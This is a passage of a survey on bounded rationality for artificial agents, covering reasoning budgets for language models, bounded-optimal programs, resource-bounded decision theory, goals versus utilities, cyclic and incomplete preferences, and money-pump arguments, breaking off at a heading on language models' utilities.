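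Callaway and colleagues' method assumes that more computation improves decisions on average. This holds for an agent that interprets its results correctly and can ignore useless ones. A language model may be unable to ignore a bad argument it has written. Extra reasoning can then make its decisions worse on average, even when that reasoning is free and instant, so a developer can't choose how long the model should reason by considering only price and delay.

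For agents that fix software, more reasoning may help but not be worth the money. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on real programming problems. With high reasoning effort it solved 29.1% of them for $1,400, and with low effort it solved 21.0% for $400. They also ran the low-effort version twice and kept the attempt that showed fewer signs of overthinking, such as planning at length instead of checking results in the software. This solved 27.3% for $800. High effort solved 1.8 percentage points more than this for an extra $600, so the better choice depends on how much each solution is worth.

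These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may be less easily distracted. The best reasoning length will also differ between tasks. A developer can estimate it by running the same model with several reasoning limits on a sample of its actual work, then comparing the value of the additional correct answers with the cost of the additional reasoning.

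## The best program for a given machine

A developer who limits how long a language model may reason usually sets one limit for thousands of questions. That limit may be the best one to set even though it will be too short for some questions and too long for others. Russell and Subramanian apply the same reasoning to an agent's whole program. They ask which program a designer should put on a given machine, considering all the situations the agent may face.

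### From acts to programs

An agent following expected utility theory chooses the best act, while one following Good's type II rationality chooses the best course of thinking that leads to an act. If we judge each decision separately, an agent can never justify settling for a worse course of thinking. But a designer can, because a chess program, for example, may win more games with a crude rule for directing its search than with a refined rule that takes longer to apply.

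Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs, which are what designers control. An agent function gives the agent's action at each moment, and it is feasible if some program on the machine produces it. The machine, or architecture, M can run any program l in a finite set L_M. In each time step, M takes the program, the agent's internal state and the latest percept, carries out finitely many instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action.

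A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of the history that results when program l runs on machine M, given the probabilities of the environments in E. A bounded-optimal program is then:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

Unlike the optimal agent function, f_opt, the function produced by the best program for a given machine is always feasible, because that program is chosen only from those the machine can run.

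The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program may or may not represent it. A mail sorter, for example, can maximise the number of correctly sorted letters without storing a value for a correctly sorted letter.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian admit they can't yet say which.

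### Three procedures and a deadline

The best program can be identified for a much simpler agent, one that has a few decision procedures, each with a known run time and a known quality. A procedure's quality is the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a fixed list of procedures that the agent runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the agent follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

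In their example there are three procedures:

| Procedure | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the designer knows the deadline is at 7 seconds, the best program is the slow procedure alone, which scores 0.7. Running anything else first would prevent it from finishing. A single procedure is also best when there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the score by a fixed amount. Here every procedure gains 0.1 of quality per second, so the slow one is best as long as that amount is less than 0.1.

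Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent notices it only when it arrives:

| Program | Procedures finish at | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Quick, medium | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

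The full list beats the slow procedure alone, even though the slow procedure in the list never finishes in time. But the list only ties with the medium procedure, so this example doesn't show that a list can beat every procedure run alone. It would if the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3. Running the quick procedure before the medium one would then score 0.30, while no procedure run alone would score more than 0.25.

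A program's performance profile gives, for each possible deadline, the quality of the action the agent would take. For the full list, the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds, 0.5 until 14 seconds, and 0.7 after that. When all deadlines in an interval are equally likely, the program's expected value is the average of its profile over that interval. For deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, this is (0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 3)/10 = 0.25. If one program's profile is never below another's, the first program is at least as good under any distribution of deadlines.

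### Sorting mail

The mail sorter from the earlier argument about timing has this structure. It reads each postcode with a neural network, and the next letter's arrival is the deadline. Russell and Subramanian based it on a real machine that had a single network on a chip. They simulated a choice of 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9t) of postcodes correctly, which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. If no network finishes in time, the machine sends the letter to a reject bin.

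An optimal list never needs to run a better procedure before a worse one. Even with this restriction, 40 networks allow 2^40 lists, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian find the best one by building up from the best shorter lists, which takes on the order of a million steps here.

The best list and the best single network both did the most useful work per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the list did about 7% better on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the list's advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, because a fast network had already supplied an answer when a slower one ran out of time. The list also handled irregular arrivals better.

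The accuracy curve was an assumption, so the 7% is not a forecast for a real sorting office. But the example shows that the designer does the optimising before the program runs. The finished program runs the designer's list of networks, without calculating expected utilities or doing any metareasoning.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A slightly faster computer can change which list is best, which makes exact optimality a poor basis for general theory. Computer scientists have a similar problem with running times, and usually ignore constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do the same in defining asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀:

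V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is machine M made k times faster or given k times as much memory. The program may do worse than its rivals on equal hardware, but a fixed k is enough for it to match them however complex the environment becomes. If the program needs an enormous k, meeting the definition guarantees little about its performance on M.

A universal program meets this standard for every pattern of deadlines or penalties for delay in a family, as long as the ranking of the actions themselves stays the same. Russell and Subramanian build one that runs, in turn, the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, the universal program first does nothing, then runs the quick procedure twice, and then runs the slow one.

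The program that runs the doubling series needs a machine four times as fast to guarantee that it matches any rival. Suppose a rival has t seconds. The next deadline in the series is less than 2t, and running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than twice as long, or 4t. On the faster machine, this takes less than t seconds. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the total speed-up required is four times the speed-up they need.

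With the deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program scores 0.55 on the faster machine, while the best list scores 0.25 on the original machine. Most of that gain comes from the hardware, since a list designed for the faster machine would score 0.58 and the universal program scores only 0.16 on the original machine. Designers should therefore use the deadlines if they know them, and can otherwise use more computing power to make the agent robust.

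The universal program also needs a stopping condition. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers utility, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, and the program is then a satisficer that stops when a procedure reaches that level.

### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews two other ways of building computational limits into decision theory. In the first, the agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on the payoff and is reduced by the program's complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program size, or how hard the program is to think of.

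In one example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent can say whether a number is prime, winning $1,000 if it is right and losing $1,000 if it is wrong, or it can pass and receive $1. An agent that knew all the number's properties when choosing its program would choose one that immediately printed the right answer. Halpern and colleagues prevent this by letting the agent be uncertain about facts of mathematics, as Lipman does, and about how long each program will run. If the agent thinks a quick test is right two times out of three, the test has an expected payoff of $333, so it is better than passing unless running it costs more than $332.

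When computation reduces an agent's utility, information that standard theory treats as worthless can also have value. Suppose a safe contains a valuable secret and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, so the standard calculation gives those digits no value. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and an agent that loses utility with each attempt should be willing to buy them.

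### Agents with only a few states

The other approach limits the agent instead of penalizing its computation. The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with N internal states and no memory other than its current state. It moves between states in response to what it observes.

Andrea Wilson worked out the best automaton for an agent that receives a long series of signals and must eventually decide which of two hypotheses is true. According to Halpern and colleagues, this automaton responds only to the strongest signal for each hypothesis. Its states form a line, from most confident in one hypothesis to most confident in the other, and it very rarely leaves the state at either end.

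This reproduces belief polarisation, in which people who see the same evidence end up further apart. For example, two jurors each have five states, numbered from 0 (convinced of innocence) to 4 (convinced of guilt). One starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. The early evidence suggests innocence, so they move to states 0 and 1. The later evidence points to guilt, which is the truth. The juror in state 1 moves to state 4 and votes guilty, while the other is probably still in state 0 and votes innocent. A juror with unlimited memory would count all the evidence, so its order would make no difference.

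The jurors' mistake results from making the best use of five states. Lewis, Howes and Singh apply bounded optimality to human thought more generally, explaining behaviour by mechanisms adapted both to a person's surroundings and to the mind and brain. As with resource-rational analysis, though, a match with human behaviour is weak evidence on its own. For example, penalising an agent for each piece of evidence it gathers also produces polarisation, because the agent stops gathering evidence once it is confident enough.

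Halpern and colleagues also studied an agent in a changing world. In each round, the agent either plays safe and gets 0, or takes a risk that pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. It receives evidence about whether times are good or bad only when it takes the risk. Good and bad times are equally common, and the world switches between them with probability 0.001 per round. Even an agent that always knew whether times were good or bad would average only 0.5 per round. A simple automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15.

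Halpern and colleagues proved that these automata come close to the best possible average as the number of states grows, if changes are rare enough. But they were unable to work out the best automaton for a given number of states, even a very small number.

Limiting an agent's memory to N states is bounded optimality for one kind of machine. This suits a robot with a fixed onboard computer. If an agent rents computing time, a penalty for the states it uses is more suitable. The two approaches can give the same result, since the right penalty will lead an agent to choose an automaton with N states.

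### Does this settle the dispute?

A defender of optimisation could argue that when a satisficer or a BDI agent does well, it does so because it is close to the best program for its machine. On this view, process models only supply candidate programs, which are then evaluated using the optimal rule.

Much of the bounded optimality view is right. The Tileworld experiments ranked bold and cautious agents by their scores, which is the ranking bounded optimality calls for. The view also explains why Rosie the repair robot can have a good design and still use the worse picture tube. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) goes further and says that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a limited agent, and that we can only ask which configuration will do best on average over the decisions the agent will face.

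Some program meets this standard by definition, because a finite set of scores always has a maximum. But the formula doesn't show whether the best program uses aspiration levels, stable plans, a table of answers or something nobody has thought of. Russell and Subramanian expected that the details of the best designs might be "rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in finding them. Until someone finds those designs, process models are a main source of programs worth trying.

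Searching for the best program also takes work, which V leaves out. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a related quantity, acquisition depth, as the least work needed to bring a system into a state where it has a required capability. If the designer counts the work of searching, the best program may not be worth finding. But deciding how long to search is another stopping problem, and the regress that Savage feared now applies to the designer.

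*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to how people learn patterns. Its model searches for a short program that generates the pattern, with one budget for exploring programs and another for revising earlier choices. A learner may therefore miss a good program because of the order in which it explored. Designers can miss one for the same reason. In practice, they stop when a program is good enough, which is satisficing applied to the choice of program rather than the choice of action.

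The best program also depends on the environments and utilities that the designer assumed. The slow procedure is ideal for a deadline at 7 seconds but scores nothing if the deadline comes at 6. More computing time would help with a mistake about the deadline, but not with a mistake about what the designer values.

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that how well a compute-limited policy performs can depend heavily on the environment. They limit how long a policy may compute before each action, and construct a problem with short tasks for training and longer ones for testing. The best policy within the limit matches the unrestricted optimum on every training task but is arbitrarily worse on infinitely many of the longer tasks. A designer who knew only the training scores would have no warning of this. The theorem shows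 that such problems exist, not that they are common.

Under bounded optimality, designers therefore use optimisation to judge programs when they can specify what the agent will face and what counts as success. This leaves open how the agent should deliberate, which is the question process models were developed to answer.

### Is training a search for the best program?

Designers now often train a neural network instead of writing decision procedures by hand. The network's structure, much like a machine, limits how much can be computed. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, act as the program. On this view, training under a limit on computation is a search for a bounded-optimal program.

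In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) treat designing a learning agent as the problem of maximising its long-run average reward, subject to a limit on computation per time step. They think an exact solution is probably intractable even in simple environments, but that the objective is still useful for comparing designs. They suggest that neural networks and gradient descent, which adjusts the networks' weights in small steps that reduce error, are popular because they achieve a good reward for the computation they use.

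Some evidence suggests that training adapts networks in a roughly optimal way. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sets of related tasks. In one set, a network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next one. Some networks behaved as if the urn had to be one they had seen in training, and others as if it could contain any mixture. A formula with three fitted parameters, which balanced accuracy against complexity, predicted almost perfectly which strategy a network would follow at each stage of training.

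With a moderate number of urns, networks first learned the general strategy, then switched to memorising as training continued. Memorising did better on the training urns and worse on new ones. Poor performance in new environments is also the main weakness of searching for the best program for the training environments, so one would expect such a search to produce this pattern. But the formula assumes that networks have a bias towards simple strategies, which differs from a limit on running time, and the tasks were far simpler than those of a working agent.

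The network's structure also determines which programs the search can find. Ghugare and colleagues built a network that applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without more weights. Across 31 tasks, results generally improved with more repetitions, often up to about five. The network also performed better on longer tasks than ordinary networks with up to five times as many weights. A designer who only enlarges the network may therefore miss better programs.

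Even if the set of programs being searched contains a suitable one, the search may not find it. *Emergent Models* (2026) describes training very simple systems, such as Turing machines, by randomly changing their initial programs and keeping the improvements. A suitable program exists, and the search can reach it in principle but may take arbitrarily long. Gradient descent is much more efficient where it applies, but it can also fail by settling on weights that no small change improves.

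Russell and Subramanian could calculate how close learning would come to the optimum for their simple agents. Suppose each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth. The resulting program is then within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the optimum. Nobody has comparable figures for a large network trained on open-ended tasks. Its training may also reward only a proxy for the designer's utility function. The aim of such training can accurately be called a search for the best program, but that doesn't establish that the result is close to the best.

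A single training run may be the wrong way to find a program for an agent much smaller than its world. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts electricity prices, which follow different patterns in summer and winter. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a network too small to store both should relearn the current one each season. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of its environment, which is therefore always bigger than the agent, and describes a setting in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This is compatible with bounded optimality, because a program that keeps learning is still a program. But the designer then has to look for a good way of learning rather than a good final set of weights.

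Designers can still compare two trained systems without knowing the best possible one. Sunehag defines a system's "grasp" as its performance at each limit on work, given a fixed amount of outside information. This is a modern counterpart of a performance profile. Letting a trained model reason for longer moves it along its profile, while further training can change the profile itself. If one system reaches every level of performance with no more work than another, it is at least as good at any limit. If their profiles cross, the better choice depends on how much computation the designer can use for each task.

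## What becomes of utilities and preferences

So far, designers have compared programs using a utility function that they supply. The agent itself may not contain a utility function. A satisficer has an aspiration level instead, and a BDI agent has goals and plans. Leaving utilities out of the agent changes what a designer can express about what matters and may also allow the agent's choices to conflict with one another.

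### Two readings of utility

Cariani quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on an ambiguity in how people use decision theory. In simple applications, people start with probabilities and utilities and calculate which act is best. The usual justifications of the theory rely on representation theorems, which start with preferences and derive probabilities and utilities from them.

Utility in the derived sense summarizes an agent's preferences. An observer may infer from a robot's choices that a full battery has a utility of 8, even though the robot doesn't store that number anywhere. In the other sense, utility is a number in the robot's program that the robot uses in deciding what to do, so changing the number changes its behavior. Cariani calls this second quantity "desirability" to distinguish it from derived utility.

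An agent that uses numerical desirabilities to make decisions needs a fixed scale for them. Suppose a robot reconsiders its plan whenever a new option is at least 5 points more desirable than the current one. If the designer multiplies every desirability by ten and leaves the threshold at 5, the ranking of the options stays the same, but the robot reconsiders far more often. Cariani regards this as a minor problem because the designer can set the threshold for a particular scale.

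Derived utilities can also badly misrepresent what an agent wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who has a clear idea of what makes him happy but, through some fault, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them, but it ranks the options in the reverse order of his wishes. In a milder example, someone choosing between two job candidates always takes the file on top of the pile. If candidate A's file is on top, an observer who sees only the choice would conclude that the chooser prefers A.

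A programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong can build an agent that consistently prefers the outcomes it was meant to avoid. So a theorem showing that an agent acts as if it maximised a utility function tells us that its choices form a consistent pattern, but not that its designer intended that pattern.

### Goals and the factory scheduler

Many artificial agents have goals instead of utilities. A goal divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't, which makes it easy to state and to check. But a goal of on-time delivery doesn't distinguish an order that is an hour late from one that is two weeks late. Goals also don't determine how much of one aim to give up for another, or whether to pay more for a 95% chance of success instead of a 60% chance.

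Thomason's factory scheduler shows what goals leave out and what utilities require. Suppose it has two possible schedules for the day, which do differently on its four aims:

| | Late orders | Average days in process | Idle machine hours | Jobs moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 1 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| Schedule B | 4 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

If the goals are at most two late orders, seven days in process, 30 idle hours and ten jobs moved, neither schedule meets them all. A misses two goals and B misses one, but choosing B for that reason would treat three extra late orders as less important than nine extra moved jobs and 20 extra idle hours.

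A utility function would settle the matter if someone could supply the weights. The designer might ask each manager how many idle hours they would accept to prevent one late order. The sales manager says 50 and the production manager says 4. After more questions of this kind, the designer has two sets of penalty points:

| | Late order | Day in process | Idle hour | Job moved | Total for A | Total for B |
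|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 36 | 55.5 |
| Production | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 58 | 41 |

Sales prefers A and production prefers B. Averaging the two sets of weights gives A 47 points and B 48.25, so A wins, since lower is better. But doubling all of production's weights would represent the same preferences, and the averages would then be 76 for A and 68.75 for B, so B would win. The result depends on the choice of unit, which the managers' preferences do not determine. Thomason adds that it is hard to assign probabilities to everything that might happen in a system with so many interacting parts.

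The same difficulty arises with a single user. *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* acknowledges that numerical utilities have clear computational advantages, but calls translating a user's preferences into them a non-trivial problem.

An agent can sometimes avoid measuring utilities precisely. In *Decisions by Inexperienced Agents*, Jacko considers someone choosing a house or a thesis supervisor. This person learns a little about every candidate, drops the clearly worse ones, and investigates the rest more closely. If one house is worth between 70 and 90 and another between 40 and 60, the buyer can reject the second without narrowing either range. This saves a lot of effort when the options differ widely. It doesn't help the scheduler, whose managers disagree about the weights rather than the facts.

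The designer could instead keep both sets of weights and let the scheduler prefer one schedule to another only when both managers would. Suppose schedule C is the same as A but has 45 idle hours. The scheduler prefers A to C but has no preference between B and either of them. Its preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

### Choosing by checklist

Some agents that never calculate a utility still rank all their options. A car buyer might ask first for a price below €30,000, then for a manual gearbox, then for an Italian make. At each step, the buyer discards the cars that lack the property, unless all the remaining cars lack it.

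| Car | Below €30,000 (a) | Manual (b) | Italian (c) | 4a + 2b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Price eliminates car 3. Neither remaining car is a manual, so the gearbox makes no difference, and the last property eliminates car 2. The buyer takes car 1, which also has the highest weighted score if each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0. The score always gives the same answer as the checklist because each weight is greater than the sum of the weights after it.

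Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, prove that anyone who chooses by checklist acts as if maximising a preference relation. The yes-or-no answers about whether an option has each property, taken in checklist order, form the digits of a binary number that serves as the option's utility. Three properties can sort cars into eight grades, and 20 can sort them into more than a million. They conclude, against Simon, that maximising utility can take very little computation.

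That conclusion holds only if the agent can easily tell whether an option has each property. To distinguish a million grades in 20 steps, the first property has to separate the top half of the ranking from the bottom half, and there may be no simple way to describe the top half. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who withholds an antibiotic if a child has had a fever for less than two days, withholds it if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. They point out that one complicated property could replace the checklist but might be harder to use.

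Checklists can include trade-offs. A limit of 800 calories on a meal of meat and potatoes allows more meat if there are fewer potatoes. The scheduler's checklist could likewise include the property "fewer than 50 penalty points", but then someone would again have to choose the weights.

Utilities from a checklist also cannot guide choices between gambles, because a checklist shows only the order of the options and expected utility also depends on the distances between them. Suppose the buyer can choose between a car that scores 4 and a gamble with an equal chance of a car that scores 7 or one that scores 0. The sure car has the higher expected score, 4 against 3.5. Squaring every score would fit the buyer's choices among cars equally well, but the gamble would then have the higher expected score, 24.5 against 16.

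### Two criteria that produce a cycle

An agent can apply fixed criteria in a fixed order and still make choices that no utility function fits. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) describe a commuter choosing among three routes to work. She first rules out any route that has clearly more traffic than another available route, then takes the shortest of those left. Route C is the shortest, A is longer and B is the longest. B has less traffic than C, but she can't compare the traffic on the other pairs. When only two routes are available, she therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and no utility function can represent that cycle.

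Road closures sometimes leave her with only two routes:

| Open routes | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Length | A |
| B and C | Traffic | B |
| A and C | Length | C |
| A, B and C | Traffic rules out C, then length | A |

Offered two options at a time, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can fit these choices, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

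The car buyer avoids such a cycle because each car has or lacks a property regardless of what else is for sale. The commuter's traffic criterion compares routes with each other and leaves some pairs undecided. If she could rank all three routes by traffic, the cycle would disappear. Her other criterion is an ordinary ranking by length, so the cycle doesn't require an unusual second criterion. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, find that cycles arise in general even when the first criterion is transitive and the second is a standard preference.

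Two criteria do not explain every pattern of choice. Suppose someone chooses route B over A and B over C when only two routes are open, but chooses A or C when all three are open. Neither A nor C can eliminate B on traffic or length, so an agent with those two criteria would have chosen B. Observing someone's choices could therefore prove Manzini and Mariotti's account wrong, and a good account of deliberation should be testable in this way.

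Cycles like the commuter's are common. In one experiment that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of people made at least one cycle among only three options. They also report a study in which grey jays went down a tube to get raisins. All the birds chose one raisin 28 centimetres down the tube over two at 42, and two at 42 over three at 56, but none chose one at 28 over three at 56.

### Satisficing and the order of options

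Whether a single ranking fits a satisficer's choices depends on the order in which the satisficer examines its options. Suppose a purchasing program examines suppliers alphabetically and accepts the first with a rating of at least 4. Adams has a rating of 4.1, Baker 4.8 and Clark 3.9. The program always takes Adams if Adams is available, and otherwise Baker if Baker is available, so the ranking Adams, Baker, Clark fits all of its choices. But the ranking is a misleading guide to what the program's owner wants, because it puts Adams above Baker, the better supplier.

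If the order varies, the program may choose Adams on Monday and Baker on Tuesday from the same three suppliers. No strict ranking fits both choices. Rubinstein and Salant show that one can still describe a simple satisficer as ranking options on only two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and breaking ties by list order. On this description, the program is indifferent between ratings of 4.1 and 4.8.

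Satisficing is hard to tell apart from other procedures when an observer sees only the final choices. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* that satisficing can fit any data if the observer may assume any search order for each set of options. The observer can simply suppose that every option is satisfactory and that the agent saw the chosen one first. This is why Caplin and colleagues recorded provisional choices in their experiment on sums.

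Aguiar and colleagues make the theory testable by assuming that every option has some chance of being seen first. Suppose an agent always chooses Adams over Baker, but chooses Baker over Clark only half the time. The variation suggests that Baker is satisfactory. If so, the agent should stop at Baker whenever it sees Baker before Adams, which will sometimes happen. But it always chooses Adams, so it isn't a satisficer of this kind.

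An agent needs more internal states if its choices are not to depend on the order of the options. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) measures the complexity of a procedure by the number of states it needs while going through a list. To find the best option, an agent must remember the best one it has seen so far, so it needs nearly as many states as there are options. A satisficer needs only one state, which records that it has not yet found an acceptable option. Salant proves that every procedure with fewer states than utility maximisation chooses differently for some reorderings of the list.

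The order can matter a great deal in practice. Salant reports that a 1981 internal study by American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on the screen 53% of the time. A computer needs only about ten bits to remember the best of 1,000 flights, so memory is seldom a good reason to accept order effects. Evaluating every flight may take a long time, which a satisficer avoids by stopping at the first acceptable one.

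### Priorities instead of numbers

Designers who can't obtain utilities often rank the agent's aims without weighting them. In many BDI programs, this ranking is just the order in which the programmer wrote the rules. In *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers object that this leaves the preferences implicit and makes the program harder to reuse. They propose stating qualitative preferences separately.

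Qualitative decision theory makes such preferences precise enough to define a best decision. Dastani and van der Torre's version compares decisions by the desires they leave unreached. One decision is at least as good as another if, for every desire that only the first leaves unreached, there is a more important one that only the second leaves unreached. When the desires are strictly ranked, this works like the car buyer's checklist. With three desires, the agent acts as if it lost 4 points for missing the most important one, 2 for the next and 1 for the last.

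These priorities are easier to obtain than weights, but they don't let the agent trade a small amount of one thing for a large amount of another. If on-time delivery ranks highest, the factory scheduler will accept any number of idle hours to prevent one late order. A conditional desire can also have a loophole. An agent that refuses every order never violates the desire "if we accept an order, deliver it on time", so the designer would need to add a desire to accept orders.

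*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) uses priorities to settle conflicts among an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of rules. The agent starts with its observations and applies its belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the component with the next highest priority, returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences, and continues. It skips any rule that would contradict what it has already accepted.

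There are 24 ways to order four components. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would be guilty of wishful thinking. The order of the other three determines the type of agent. Suppose an agent has planned to attend a conference this weekend but also has an obligation to visit a relative, and can't do both:

| Priority after beliefs | What the agent does |
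|---|---|
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Accepts the conference first, finds that the visit is now impossible, and goes to the conference |
| Obligations, intentions, desires | Accepts the visit first, finds that the conference is now impossible, and visits the relative |

An agent with utilities would go wherever it expected the better result, so its choice might depend on how ill the relative was. The first agent in the table goes to the conference unless something prompts it to reconsider its intentions. Its behaviour is easier to predict because it ignores information that may matter.

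Settling conflicts one at a time can also lead an agent to overlook consequences. Broersen and colleagues discuss Al, who has promised incompatible favours to Bob and Chris. Al might drop the favour for Bob because it is trivial, but he would then be obliged to tell Bob, and failing to do that would seriously damage his reputation. The full version of the architecture therefore works out several complete sets of commitments before choosing one. The designer also has to supply the method for choosing.

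### The money pump

Cyclic choices and missing preferences may look like harmless side effects of a convenient design. The best-known argument that they are a defect is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Applied to the commuter, it has four premises:

1. She prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. She would pay €1 to exchange a season ticket for one she prefers.
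3. She decides on each exchange by comparing the ticket she has with the one on offer.
4. Preferences are irrational if they lead someone to pay for what she already had.

She starts with a ticket for A. She pays €1 to exchange it for C, another €1 to exchange C for B, and another €1 to exchange B for A. She now has her original ticket and €3 less, and she is willing to start again.

The third premise fails if she looks ahead. Suppose she knows there will be exactly three offers. When she has ticket C, she can see that exchanging it for B will lead her to exchange B for A. Her choice is therefore between C and A, and she prefers C, so she stops after losing €1. Philosophers have since designed more elaborate pumps that work on people who look ahead. The commuter would also have avoided the repeated losses if she could have chosen from all three tickets at once, because her procedure then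 selects A.

Cyclic preferences can harm an agent even when no one exploits them. If a factory scheduler preferred schedule A to B, B to C, and C to A, it would keep switching schedules, and every change would disrupt the work. This is a good practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences in an agent that can revise its choices.

The argument for complete preferences is different. Recall that the scheduler prefers schedule A to C, which is the same but with five more idle hours, and has no preference between B and either. The argument then needs three more premises:

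1. If the scheduler has no preference between two schedules, it may switch from one to the other.
2. What it may choose depends only on the schedules still available, not on those it has given up.
3. Preferences are irrational if they allow a series of choices that ends with something worse than an option the agent could have kept.

The scheduler may therefore switch from A to B and later from B to C, ending up with five extra idle hours and no benefit in return. This couldn't happen if it rated B exactly as good as both A and C, because A and C would then have to be equally good.

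The pump against the commuter is stronger than the one against the scheduler. Her preferences require her to make each exchange, while the scheduler's preferences allow it to switch but would also have allowed it to stay with A.

### Remembering what it turned down

Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the scheduler refuses C, because it prefers A to C. If it had started with B and never had the chance to run A, it could still switch to C. Sami Petersen formally stated a related rule in the same year and proved that it keeps agents with incomplete preferences from following such losing strategies.

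This policy rejects the premise that only the available options matter. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends the completeness argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks a rational agent should not let abandoned options affect its choice. Under the policy, two schedulers with the same preferences and prospects can face the same choice between B and C, yet the one that turned down A may not choose C while the other may. That scheduler has a reason to avoid C, which would complete a series of choices that it could have seen was a mistake, though the difference in treatment is somewhat odd. If the policy prevents losses, its dependence on the past is a weak objection for someone designing an agent.

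It may be harder to implement, because the agent has to keep a record of the options it turned down, recognise the same option when it returns in another form, and pass the record on if another program takes over. A factory could easily keep such a log, but an agent that works for months on open-ended tasks gives up many options without listing them.

No single ranking describes what the scheduler would do in every history, so its memory does not implicitly complete its preferences. After switching from A to B, the scheduler behaves as if it preferred B to C, but it would not behave this way if it had gone from B to C.

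John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different difficulty in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can often benefit from making them more complete. Suppose the scheduler changes its plans only if both managers benefit. A change on Monday would give the sales manager 5 points and take 1 from the production manager, while a change on Tuesday would do the reverse. The scheduler would reject each change on its own, even though the two together would leave each manager 4 points better off.

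If the scheduler considers the two days together, it can accept this package without deciding how many idle hours a late order is worth, since both managers gain. If it doesn't know which changes will become possible, it may have to agree in advance to accept some losses for one manager in return for likely gains later, and such an agreement begins to fix the relative weights. So there is some pressure towards complete preferences, depending on what the agent expects to face. The money pump shows that an artificial agent without a utility function has to consider its choices as a series, which takes memory or planning. It doesn't show that every artificial agent needs a utility function.

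### Do language models have coherent utilities?

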